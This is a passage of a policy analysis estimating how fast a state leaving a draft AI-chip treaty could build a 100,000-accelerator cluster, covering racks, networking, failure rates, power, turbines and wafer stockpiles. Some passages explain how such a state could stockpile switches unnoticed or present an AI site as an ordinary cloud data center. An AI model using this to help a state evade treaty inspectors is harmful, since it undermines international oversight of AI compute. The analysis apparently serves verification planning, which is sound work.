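Eighteen trays slide into each rack, which also holds switch trays, coolant pipes, and power shelves that convert the building's alternating current to 50 volts of direct current. About 5,000 copper cables at the back link the accelerators to the switches (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). If one cable in 10,000 were faulty, 39% of racks would have at least one bad cable. After assembly, technicians fill the coolant loop, check for leaks, and run the rack at full load.

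A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs about 1,400 racks, which hold 25,000 trays. Andrew Bell, who runs hardware engineering at Nvidia, says in Fast Company's *Where Nvidia is going, it doesn’t need cables* that a tray took two to three hours to assemble, and that early on only about 20% came out right on the first try. If workers had to repeat the whole job until each tray worked, 500 workstations running 20 hours a day would need a month at a 20% success rate and six days at 100%. Repairs usually take less time than starting over, so a month is probably an overestimate. The accelerators would arrive over several months, so assembly could keep up. Other companies could make the racks, power shelves and cooling equipment while the logic wafers were still in fabrication.

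### The ramp of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks

Design faults took longer to fix than assembly faults. Each rack draws about 125 kW, while most data centers allow for 12 to 20 kW per rack. DatacenterDynamics, citing The Information, reports that the accelerators overheated when linked together and that Nvidia asked suppliers to change the rack several times. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, citing the *Financial Times*, also lists coolant leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. These problems emerged in late 2024. Suppliers spent "several months" on them and began shipping racks at the end of March 2025. TweakTown reported a forecast that peak shipments could slip to the second or third quarter.

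The racks may not have caused all of the delay. SemiAnalysis called most of their problems minor and attributed the cut in shipments mainly to Blackwell's design, though it probably made that judgment before the faults of late 2024.

The trouble continued after delivery. Patel and Nishball report that the copper links at the back of the rack were unreliable even after extensive burn-in, and that operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. Operators did no large training runs on the racks for at least eight months, counting from late 2024. But they could still use their older H100s for important jobs, so they had little reason to start a large run on unreliable racks. A state with no other cluster would probably have started sooner and put up with more crashes.

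Later racks were easier to build. Tom's Hardware reported that the move to the next version, GB300, was smoother because server makers had learned from GB200, although GB200 racks still leaked. For the Vera Rubin generation, Nvidia replaced most of the cables inside each tray with a circuit board that the other parts plug into. Bell says that a tray now takes five minutes to assemble, and that a new factory gets 95% of trays right the first time. Wccftech repeats a claim that installation has fallen from two days to two hours, presumably for a whole rack. These are Nvidia's own figures for a product it was promoting, but removing about 50 cables from a tray would save time.

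A withdrawing state could avoid much of this by building servers with eight accelerators each, as companies did with the H100. Nvidia still offers Blackwell and Rubin in that form. Fewer accelerators would share each set of fast links, but a single fault would disable eight instead of 72. The delays of 2025 are therefore good evidence of what a state would face if it attempted a new, very dense rack, but weak evidence if it copied an older server.

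### How many switches and transceivers the network needs

The fast links inside a rack or server usually run over copper, which is cheap and reliable. But at the newest speeds, copper reaches only about a meter, according to Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025). Longer links use optical fiber with a transceiver at each end. A transceiver is a small module that uses a laser to turn electrical signals into light and a detector to turn incoming light back into electrical signals. The fibers lead to switches, whose chips forward each packet of data toward its destination.

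A switch has a fixed number of ports, so engineers stack switches in tiers. Leaf switches connect to the accelerators, spine switches connect the leaves, and core switches connect the spines. In a full-speed network, the switches below the top tier use half their ports for links down and half for links up. If each switch has k ports, two tiers can connect k²/2 accelerators and three tiers can connect k³/4. That is 2,048 and 65,536 accelerators with 64-port switches, or 8,192 and 524,288 with 128-port switches. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators therefore needs three tiers of 128-port switches or four tiers of 64-port switches.

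If each accelerator has one 400-gigabit-per-second network port, a full-speed network has 100,000 links at each tier, so three tiers need 300,000 links and 600,000 transceivers. The switches need 500,000 ports (200,000 in each of the two lower tiers and 100,000 at the top), or about 3,900 switches.

Real networks are usually smaller. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, say that nobody builds a full-speed network for a cluster this large. Companies instead build groups of accelerators with fast links inside each group and fewer links between groups. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, describe Meta's network for over 100,000 GPUs, which has 2.8 times as much bandwidth within zones as between them.

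| Network for 100,000 accelerators | Switches | Transceivers | Transceivers if the first link is copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tiers, 64 ports, full speed | 10,900 | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| Three tiers, 128 ports, full speed | 3,900 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Three tiers, 128 ports, top tier 2.8 times slower | 2,900 | 470,000 | 270,000 |
| Two tiers, 128 ports, 13 unconnected islands | 2,300 | 400,000 | 200,000 |

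NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* describes a newer switch with 144 ports, which would reduce the number of switches needed from 3,900 to about 3,500. Modules that carry two links each would nearly halve the number of transceivers.

Switch chips compete with accelerators for wafers. Chiam and colleagues report that the newest ones use the same TSMC 3 nm process as Rubin, as do the signal-processing chips in the fastest transceivers. But 3,900 switch chips would take only about 90 wafers, even if each were as large as an accelerator die and had the same yield. The switches inside 72-GPU racks would take about 600 more, since the cluster would need 25,000 chips at 18 per GB200 rack. The accelerators would take roughly 5,000 wafers. Vera Rubin racks have twice as many switch chips as GB200 racks. Some switches also compete for packaging and substrates. Nvidia's Spectrum-6,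 for example, has eight smaller dies around its main die in a single package.

A state with idle phone-processor factories could spare these wafers, but it would need a switch design. Designing a chip takes three years, by the rule of thumb used for memory. If the state's companies had no suitable design, it would have to buy switches beforehand or take them from existing data centers. A stockpile of 3,900 switches might attract little attention, because cloud companies use many of the same Ethernet switches for ordinary work and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't list network equipment separately.

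It is harder to tell how scarce lasers and transceivers were in 2026. The shortages Chiam and colleagues discuss are in logic wafers, memory, packaging, data centers and power, which suggests optics weren't the tightest constraint early in the year, though they may still have been scarce. Demand for transceivers was rising because a Vera Rubin rack doubles each accelerator's bandwidth to other racks, usually by giving it two transceivers instead of one.

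The size of the transceiver market helps more. Nvidia had shipped 3.2 million Blackwell packages by the end of 2025, mostly within about a year, and most needed several transceivers each. The cluster has 3% as many accelerators, so it would need about 11 days of that supply. Two of the transceiver makers Patel and Nishball name, Innolight and Eoptolink, are Chinese, so China would start in a good position if the two companies could still get lasers and signal-processing chips. Another state could stockpile the modules. At 100 grams each (a guess), 600,000 of them would weigh 60 tonnes, or a few truckloads.

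### Cabling, configuration and acceptance

Patel and Nishball (2024) call the initial cabling of Nvidia's recommended layout extremely time-consuming. That layout connects the eight accelerators in a server to eight different leaf switches, up to 50 meters away, so that distant accelerators can reach each other in fewer hops. If the leaf switch is instead in the same rack as the accelerators, short copper cables can replace about 100,000 transceivers at the accelerator end alone, and the factory can test those links before shipping the rack.

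If a crew needs ten minutes to lay, connect and check one optical link, 300,000 links take 50,000 crew-hours. Two hundred crews working 20 hours a day would finish in about 12 days. Using copper for the first link would cut the optical work to about eight days. Crews can also do much of this work before the racks arrive, because they can install the links between switches without the accelerators.

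Engineers then load the switch settings and look for cables in the wrong ports. They also have to get the communication software working at full scale, where ordinary versions can fail badly. *MegaScale* (2024), a paper from ByteDance, reports that setting up the connections for a job on 2,048 GPUs initially took 1,047 seconds. One fix cut this to 361 seconds, but part of the remaining work grew with the square of the number of GPUs. If all the remaining work had grown that way, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have needed ten days to start. A second fix brought the time under 30 seconds, even on more than 10,000 GPUs. ByteDance has published the method, so a state's engineers could copy it.

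Acceptance tests come last. Operators have each accelerator multiply matrices with known answers, measure the speed of every link, and run short training jobs. They can compare their results with those Nvidia publishes from its own H100 cluster to see whether theirs is slower than it should be. Faults are easier to find in a small group, so a sensible plan is to test one rack of 72 accelerators and then keep doubling the size of the job. Reaching 100,000 accelerators takes 11 doublings. If each takes two days, which is a guess because operators rarely publish these times, the tests take about three weeks.

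Only the last few doublings have to wait for the last racks. If those racks take a week to build and test, a few days to connect and another week for final tests, the cluster works about three weeks after the last accelerator arrives. A new team would need longer. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), about language models trained partly on a brand-new cluster, says the new machines made faulty GPUs more likely and required extra maintenance and tests.

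### Why larger clusters fail more often

Because the accelerators in a training job wait for each other, one failure usually stops them all. If each accelerator causes λ failures per hour, N accelerators cause Nλ failures per hour, so the average time between failures is 1/(Nλ) hours. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements that confirm this pattern for jobs with more than 32 GPUs.

Meta's training of Llama 3 is the best-documented example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's later rates on 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) gives a figure for Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives one for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model.

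| Job | Accelerators | Time between failures or restarts | Same rate at 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 5 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B | About 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |
| Meta's largest cluster | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |

The smaller jobs probably exaggerate the problem, because some software bugs don't become more common as a job grows. The gap between 18 and 50 minutes is harder to explain, since both figures come from the same company and paper. The larger cluster may have had newer hardware, or some faults may increase faster than the number of GPUs. A state with a new cluster should expect a figure closer to 18 minutes, or worse.

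Network hardware causes few of these failures. Switches and cables accounted for 8.4% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions and 5.3% of those in the later job, far behind GPUs and their memory. Patel and Nishball calculate that a new cluster would have its first link failure after 26 minutes, but they assume that each link lasts five years on average. Alibaba measured a much lower failure rate, which *The Ghost in the Datacenter* puts at 0.057% of links a month. At that rate, 100,000 links would produce one failure about every 13 hours. Slow links may do more harm than failed ones. *TrainMover* cites a study in which network problems slowed 40 to 50% of large jobs, typically by 15 to 35%.

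Checkpoints limit the damage. Every few minutes the job saves a copy of the model and the optimizer's state, and after a failure it restarts from the last copy. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. *SPARe* gives a formula for the best interval when restarts are slow:

T = s + √(s² + 2s(f + r))

Suppose the 100,000-accelerator cluster fails every half hour, takes ten minutes to restart, and can save its progress in ten seconds (a guess). The best interval between saves is then three to four minutes. Of each half hour, restarting takes ten minutes, repeating lost work about two, and saving about one. That leaves 17 minutes of useful training, or 57%. The Llama 3 training run, on a smaller cluster, achieved over 90%.

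Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart took up to ten minutes at 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the cluster's time was useful. They then split the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU failed, only its group restarted while the others kept training, which raised useful time to 80%.

Some faults take much longer to trace. In the 32,000-GPU job, seven servers caused 37 interruptions through silent errors or invalid numbers, and engineers took hours to days to find each cause. A new team would face more of these faults and have fewer tools. Still, interruptions like these mostly lengthen the training run rather than delay its start. A state in a hurry could start training at 44% useful time and improve the cluster during the run, though a run that takes 90 days at 80% useful time would take 164 days if it stayed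 at 44%.

### Slower networks and separate islands

A state short of switches or transceivers could link its islands more loosely. The cost depends on how the training job divides the model.

Engineers usually use data parallelism between islands, in which each island trains a full copy of the model on different data. After each step, the islands average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, four islands of 25,000 accelerators, and four bytes per gradient, each island sends 1.5 times the size of the gradients, or 6 terabytes, in an efficient exchange. A step takes about 20 seconds on Meta's large cluster. If the accelerators wait during the exchange, the efficiency is as follows.

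| 400-gigabit links out of each island | Exchange time | Training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.2 seconds | 99% |
| 60 | 2 seconds | 91% |
| 6 | 20 seconds | 50% |

Each island has 25,000 such links to its own accelerators and needs less than 1% as many to the outside. Real exchanges would be slower, because traffic is uneven and one late island holds up the rest. But companies already train this way. Patel and Nishball report that one major firm connects its islands through ordinary data-center Ethernet, and that Google does something similar with its own accelerators. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes plans to spread a training run over several sites because construction and power limit what fits in one.

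Slow links inside a server reduce efficiency much more. Within a server, engineers often use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of the model over several accelerators that exchange results several times per layer. Suppose eight accelerators share layers that are 16,384 numbers wide, and each does 400 trillion operations a second. For each token, a layer takes about 6 microseconds of computing and requires each accelerator to send about 230 kilobytes. Sending that data takes 0.5 microseconds over an H100's fast links, for an efficiency of 92%, but 4.6 microseconds over a 400-gigabit network, for 57%. Other ways of dividing the model need less communication, so a state without fast links could probably do better than 57%. Even so, a state should make sure it has fast links at least within each server.

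Four unconnected islands could train separate models or run experiments, but a single large run on one of them would take four times as long. Linking them with a few dozen fibers avoids most of that delay. The fibers also let the state start training early on one finished island while crews build the others. Salpekar and colleagues designed their system so that a repaired group can rejoin a running job, and engineers could probably adapt it to add new islands as they come online.

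## The case that data-center power sets the pace

An accelerator is ready about ten weeks after its wafer, but a new data center in Northern Virginia may wait seven years for a grid connection. The seven-year wait is reported in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an article by Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and their power supplies. The article also reports that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking new requests because it had so many, and that delivery times for the main type of gas turbine have reached seven years. If a withdrawing state faced waits like these, it would accumulate accelerators that it had no power to run.

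Developers pay a lot to avoid waiting for a grid connection. An empty data center connected to the grid costs $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview. Crusoe, which is building a site in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's Stargate project, puts its cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas-fired power plants. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that at least three of Stargate's seven American sites will burn gas on site to avoid the grid queue. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 still plan to operate without any grid connection.

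These sites are much bigger than a first cluster needs. Each building at Abilene holds 50,000 Blackwell accelerators, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each building's IT power, the electricity for the computers and their network, at 103 MW. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to about 147 MW. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwells would fill two buildings and need about 300 MW. The same number of older H100s would need about 200 MW.

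### From the power station to the rack

A transformer at the power station raises the voltage to several hundred thousand volts. At high voltage the same power needs less current, so the transmission lines lose less of it as heat. A substation at the data center lowers the voltage, and smaller transformers beside the buildings lower it further. Switchgear, a set of large switches and circuit breakers, disconnects any part that develops a fault. If the main supply fails, batteries supply power until backup generators, usually diesel, start.

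Before connecting a site, the utility carries out a grid connection study. Its engineers add the new load to a model of the network and check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another line is out of service. If so, the utility may have to build new lines or enlarge substations, sometimes far from the site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a gigawatt supplies about a million American homes. Connecting a 300 MW cluster is therefore like connecting 300,000 homes at a single point, and a load that large will often require new lines or larger substations.

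Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Pumped liquid carries the heat out of the building, usually to chillers, which work like large refrigerators, or to towers that cool water by evaporation. In September 2025, Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had 121 chillers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that they could support 200 MW, so the example cluster would need about as many. Operators can't run the racks without cooling, even if the site has electricity.

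### How much of the wait is a queue

Cleanview reports that the wait for power in Northern Virginia rose from two years to as much as seven as requests surged between 2022 and 2024. Building a substation presumably doesn't take five years longer than it used to, and even the earlier two years included the study and the paperwork. So most of the seven years must be queue time, including waits for new lines that other customers also need.

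The seven-year wait for turbines applies to combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine as well. According to Cleanview, the three main manufacturers lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and they have chosen to raise prices instead of expanding much. So this wait is mostly queue time too, although Epoch AI notes that the largest American plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

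Smaller turbines are quicker to get. In December 2024, Crusoe ordered ten aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines. Satellite images of Abilene from late September 2025 show five turbines in place and five more under construction, and the power plant looks complete in images from March 2026. If these are the turbines Crusoe ordered, the whole plant took 15 months from the order, and half of it could have been running after about ten months. Other developers have since rushed to buy the same machines, so a new customer would probably wait longer.

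Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more for one. Construction times for the substations that contain them suggest how far a determined buyer can shorten that wait. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a vendor's blog post, claims that xAI built a 150 MW substation in 97 days instead of the normal two and a half years. If that's right, about 90% of the normal time is waiting and paperwork. But xAI may have found transformers that someone else had already ordered, and a state can't count on doing the same. At Abilene, a 1 GW substation was still unfinished 16 months after crews began clearing the land, and looked complete only after 26 months.

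### How Epoch AI dates a data center

Epoch AI's construction records show how long these steps take together. Epoch AI counts a project as started when satellite images or local permits show land clearing or construction. It counts a building as operational when documents indicate that it is drawing power, or when images show a finished building with its cooling and power equipment. By default, it allows 150 days after the roof is complete for crews to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the power or cooling equipment still isn't there, it postpones the operational date until it has evidence of both.

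To estimate a site's power, its researchers identify the cooling units in the images and count their fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two formulas:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. For a Google site in Omaha, its model gave 210.5 MW of cooling for seven towers with two fans each, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

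The start date is a bigger problem than the power estimates, because the records begin when crews clear the land. By then, the developer has usually bought the land, applied for permits, asked the utility for a connection and ordered equipment, which can take years. The records therefore measure construction time, which may be much shorter than the time to power (the time from requesting electricity to receiving it).

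### Forecasts and results

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that sites would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. These times were forecasts, because none of the five sites closest to 1 GW had reached it yet. Epoch AI has since dated each stage of construction at sites including Amazon's in Indiana (*Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*) and xAI's first in Memphis (*Colossus 1*). The last column in the table gives facility power, converted from IT power using the PUE values above and 147 MW per building for Abilene.

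| Site | Work began | 100,000 accelerators running | Months taken | Forecast date for 1 GW | 1 GW reached by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | September 2024 | 4 | None | Smaller site |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | December 2025 | 19 | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) |

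The three larger sites took 16, 25 and 29 months to reach 1 GW, each two to four months later than forecast. Two others may still be short of 1 GW. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta at 636 MW of IT power and Meta's Prometheus at 676 MW, or roughly 760 and 810 MW of total power. It had expected them to reach 1 GW in March and May 2026, respectively. Some of that gap comes from a correction rather than a delay, because in April Epoch AI removed several Prometheus buildings from its count after an industry expert said they weren't part of the AI site.

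A first cluster needs less than a third of a gigawatt, so the fourth column matters more. The two Colossus sites, which used existing buildings, had 100,000 accelerators running in four and eight months. The sites with new buildings took 16 and 19 months, although New Carlisle opened with far more than 100,000 chips.

Satellite images can also make a site look ready before it is. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI listed four of Abilene's eight buildings as operational. Days later, Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote that 200 MW was running, which is enough for only two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that it then moved the dates for the next two buildings from April 1 to late May and for the last two from July to November.

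A lack of electricity doesn't seem to have delayed Abilene's early buildings. The first two could use a substation built in 2022 and expanded in 2024. Building 3 appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment by mid-January 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't count it as operational until late May. Installing racks, connecting the network and fixing faults could easily have filled those four months. On-site gas also seems able to solve a power shortage. Cleanview's evidence against on-site generation is that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which runs on grid power, reached 1 GW before Abilene did. This evidence is fairly weak, because Amazon must have arranged much of its grid supply before construction began, and the records don't include that wait.

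### How Colossus 1 opened in 122 days

Colossus 1 is the best-known evidence that a company can get power in months. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes the site as a vacant factory that had belonged to Electrolux, the appliance maker, although *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) says xAI built it from scratch in 122 days. Epoch AI dates the first work, a new road, to April 24, 2024. It estimates that 25,000 H100s were running by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2, 131 days after work began.

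Utilities told xAI that power for its first cluster would take years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. So in June 2024 the company brought in mobile gas generators and ran the cluster on those. Introl adds that xAI used Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, and initially kept the supercomputer separate from the local grid. The site was receiving 150 MW from the Memphis utility by May 2025 and has since received another 150 MW. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the peak, and xAI removed most of them as the substations came online.

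Even in the fastest case, preparing the site took much longer than installing the first racks. Lockwood, an online reference page on the cluster, cites Nvidia's statement that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. That leaves over 100 days in which crews prepared the building, power and cooling. Expansion was slower than xAI's account suggests. The company has said it doubled the cluster to about 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days, but Epoch AI dates that capacity to February 2025, more than five months after the first 100,000.

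Much of the work was finished before the 122 days began. Electrolux had put up the building, in an industrial area close to a 1.1 GW gas-fired power station. Generator companies had mobile units available, and Tesla, another of Musk's companies, was already making the batteries. xAI had also tried to get a cluster through Oracle before deciding to buy its own chips, and Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs usually takes about half a year. The 122 days show how quickly a rich company can equip an empty building with parts that already exist, but not how quickly a state could do it if it had to manufacture the generators or chillers first.

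### Running a cluster on turbines

xAI repeated the method on a larger scale at Colossus 2. The Decoder reports that the company bought a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025 and later a former Duke Energy power station across the state line in Mississippi. Regulators there let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a full permit. By October 2025, less than eight months after work began, the site had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators running. In May 2026 it still had no grid power. An estimated 59 mobile turbines supplied about 1.3 GW.

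That is 22 MW per turbine, so a 300 MW cluster would need 14, plus a few spares. Between March and May 2026, xAI added 19 turbines with a capacity of about 500 MW, more than enough for the example cluster. But rental fleets are limited. xAI has reserved 1,140 MW from one company, Solaris, or 67% of its order book. The example cluster would need almost a fifth of that order book. A state with no such company on its territory would have to import turbines, buy them beforehand or use other engines. Developers in America have turned to ship engines, fuel cells and hundreds of smaller piston engines.

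Fuel supply can delay on-site generation. If the generators convert 35% of the fuel's energy to electricity, a 300 MW cluster running on diesel would burn about 2 million liters a day, or almost 70 road tankers. A state could deliver that much for a few weeks, but for a training run of several months it would want a gas pipeline. In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked the pipeline for a Stargate site there. A government in a hurry would presumably overrule such a decision, but the pipeline would still take time to build.

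Training jobs also cause sudden swings in power demand. When one accelerator fails and the rest stop, demand can fall by many megawatts instantly, then jump when the job restarts. On Meta's largest cluster, that could happen every 18 minutes. A big grid absorbs these swings more easily than a few turbines, which can't change speed or output that fast, so an isolated site needs batteries to smooth them. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of power and cooling problems. A state could tolerate some outages like these, but the lost days would accumulate.

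### Building the site before withdrawal

A state that plans to withdraw can start on the building long before it has any wafers. In the earlier example, the hundred-thousandth accelerator was ready in week 34, or about month 8. Suppose the state starts work on its site the same day it starts its first wafers, which take three months to make. If it converts an existing building as fast as xAI converted the warehouse at Colossus 2, the site is ready in month 5, about three months before the accelerators. If it puts up new buildings at Abilene's pace, the site is ready in month 16, about eight months after the accelerators.

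A 12-month notice period would remove that delay. The new buildings would be ready in month 4, well before most of the accelerators. (They would probably be ready for racks somewhat earlier, because Epoch AI's times include installing the racks.) Without a notice period, the state could still secretly decide to leave and start building a year earlier. Power would then set the pace only if the withdrawal was sudden, the site was much slower than Abilene, or the other parties stopped the work.

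Other governments would have a fair chance of noticing a new AI data center. Epoch AI's researchers identify such sites by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, and a government would have better satellites. It would be harder to tell what the site is for, because the state could describe it as an ordinary cloud data center, which might be true until the accelerators arrive. The amount of cooling per square meter of floor would be a better clue than the size of the substation, but some designs hide the cooling. Amazon's standard buildings, like those at New Carlisle, have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

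An early start also leaves some work for later, because the coolant pipes, floor strength and final wiring depend on the racks, and the racks depend on the accelerator. If the state hasn't chosen an accelerator design, it can build the substation and install the chillers, but it has to guess at the rest or leave it until the end. Copying an existing server design would avoid most of the guessing.

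### Taking power from other users

A government could take the example cluster's 300 MW from existing users instead of adding it to the grid. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have about 20 GW of facility power in total, and the cluster needs 1.5% of that. Heavy industry is another source. An aluminum smelter that makes 300,000 tonnes a year, at about 14 MWh a tonne, draws 480 MW around the clock. It already has transmission lines and a main substation, which are the parts with the longest waits.

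The state would still have to bring the power to the racks. A smelter feeds its furnaces with direct current at high amperage, so electricians would have to install different transformers, switchgear and cables behind the substation. The smelter's buildings also could not remove 300 MW of heat from rows of computers. At Colossus 2, xAI installed 121 chillers in about six months while also preparing the building, so six months is a reasonable estimate for a state that could buy chillers. If the smelter's halls were unsuitable, crews could put up simpler buildings next to the substation.

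Converting a site that already has electricity can still take more than a year. CoreWeave, a cloud company, uses a former bitcoin mine in Denton, Texas, which already had a large power supply. By Epoch AI's count, the site had no AI capacity in December 2024, the equivalent of 40,000 H100s a year later, and 130,000 in February 2026. Bitcoin machines need little networking and simpler cooling than AI chips, so the builders presumably had to replace most of what was inside. But CoreWeave also had to wait for chips and had other sites to build, so a state that made the conversion its main project would probably need less than 14 months.

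An ordinary data center is a closer match because it already has cooling, backup power and wiring. It probably couldn't power or cool Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, but it could hold older servers with eight H100s each. Such a server and its share of the network need about 11 kW, by Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1. Most data centers allow 12 to 20 kW per rack, so each rack could hold one server without new cooling. The cluster would then spread over 12,500 racks and need longer cables and more optical links.

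Few older sites have that many racks. Cleanview describes 50 MW as typical of the data centers big technology companies built over the past decade, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need at least four such sites. Splitting the cluster is manageable because a few dozen fibers between sites are enough for data-parallel training. Clearing out the old servers might take a few weeks, and the state could start with whichever site was ready first. The main drawback would be losing the services those data centers had provided, which might include computing for banks, hospitals and the government itself.

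### Buildings left behind by removed clusters

A state that violated the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues by keeping its chip factories might still have handed over its AI clusters, and inspectors might have moved them to another country years earlier. If the inspectors took only the computers, the state would still have buildings with grid connections, transformers, chillers and perhaps even the fiber between racks. It would start far ahead of xAI in 2024, which had only an empty factory.

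The old building might not suit the new accelerators, though. A hall that powered 100,000 H100s could run only about 67,000 Blackwells, because each Blackwell needs more electricity. The hall would also need liquid cooling at the racks if its old servers were air-cooled. The state could reduce the mismatch by designing its servers to suit the building, much as it might choose an older package to suit its packaging lines.

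Changing the cooling takes time even at a working site. In 2025, xAI began replacing the chillers at Colossus 1 with cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that the site's usable IT power fell from 340 to 268 MW in September and didn't recover until November. A state with no accelerators to keep running could work faster because it could shut down the whole building during the work.

Inspectors could eliminate most of this advantage by removing or disabling the chillers and main transformers when they remove the chips. The state would still have buildings and transmission lines but would need new equipment to use them. Unless it made its own or had spares in storage, it would have to wait in the same queue as other buyers.

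## The case that stockpiling leaves wafer output as the limit

A state that plans its withdrawal can put up the building early, spend years buying memory, circuit boards, switches and transformers, and expand its packaging lines. Finished accelerator wafers are harder to stockpile, because inspectors under an agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues would track AI chips from fabrication onward. If the state has everything else ready, its cluster will grow only as fast as its factories make wafers.

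How much that slows the state depends on the size of the factories. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 Blackwell-sized accelerators need about 5,000 logic wafers. The phone-wafer figures from Chiam and colleagues imply about 16,000 for the same number of Rubins, probably because that count includes the processors and switch chips that go with each Rubin. A factory that switched 1,000 wafers a month to accelerators would need 5 to 16 months to make this many, while one that switched 20,000 a month would need one to three and a half weeks.

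The large factory would then run into a different limit, because a state can stockpile parts but can't package or test a die before it exists. The first accelerator would therefore still take about ten weeks. Packaging capacity could also limit production. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs about 10,000 CoWoS wafers. At that ratio, a state switching 20,000 logic wafers a month to AI chips would need lines for 12,500 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month before logic wafers became the limit. All of TSMC's lines together could handle about 130,000 a month at the end of 2026.

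### The wafer shortage of 2026

By 2026, AI companies had spent three years securing buildings, electricity and packaging capacity, much as a withdrawing state might. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that chip production then overtook power as the tightest limit on AI growth.

Its best evidence comes from company accounts. TSMC and the major memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so they couldn't have had much new capacity ready by 2026. CNAS also reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines rose from about 70% utilization in early 2025 to around 100% by late 2025, partly because TSMC put off maintenance.

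The other evidence is weaker. TSMC's chief executive said in January 2026 that wafers were the bottleneck and power wasn't, but his company sells wafers and so has an interest in that view. OpenAI's chief executive blamed chips in February, and its chief operating officer blamed memory in March. CNAS points out that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago. That shows a shortage of running accelerators, but a lack of powered buildings would also raise rents. CNAS also gives two counterexamples. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, and a shortage of CoWoS reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

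In Chiam and colleagues' model, AI chips take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expect TSMC to fall short of wafer demand for two years because it lacks the clean-room space to add enough machines. They also say TSMC sizes its CoWoS capacity to match its 3 nm output, which may be why wafers and packaging have run short together. CNAS took its utilization figures from their article, so the two accounts aren't independent.

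This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that the four largest designers used only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025, because the two sources measure different things. Epoch AI counted everything from 3 to 5 nm, while Chiam and colleagues count only 3 nm, include server processors and network chips, and describe the year in which the main accelerator families move to that process. A withdrawing state could avoid much of the shortage by using an older process. It could also redirect phone wafers by decree, whereas Nvidia has to outbid Apple for them. The 2026 market is therefore good evidence that wafers can become the limit once buyers have secured enough of everything else, but it is little help in estimating how long a state with its own phone-chip factories would wait.

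### What a state would have to store

The table lists what a state would need for 100,000 working accelerators with eight HBM stacks each, assuming that 14% of packages fail.

| Item | Quantity | Storage life | Fits only one accelerator design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 930,000 | Over a year | No, but only designs for that HBM generation |
| Unstacked DRAM wafers | 29,000 | Years (guess) | No, but usually only one maker's stacks |
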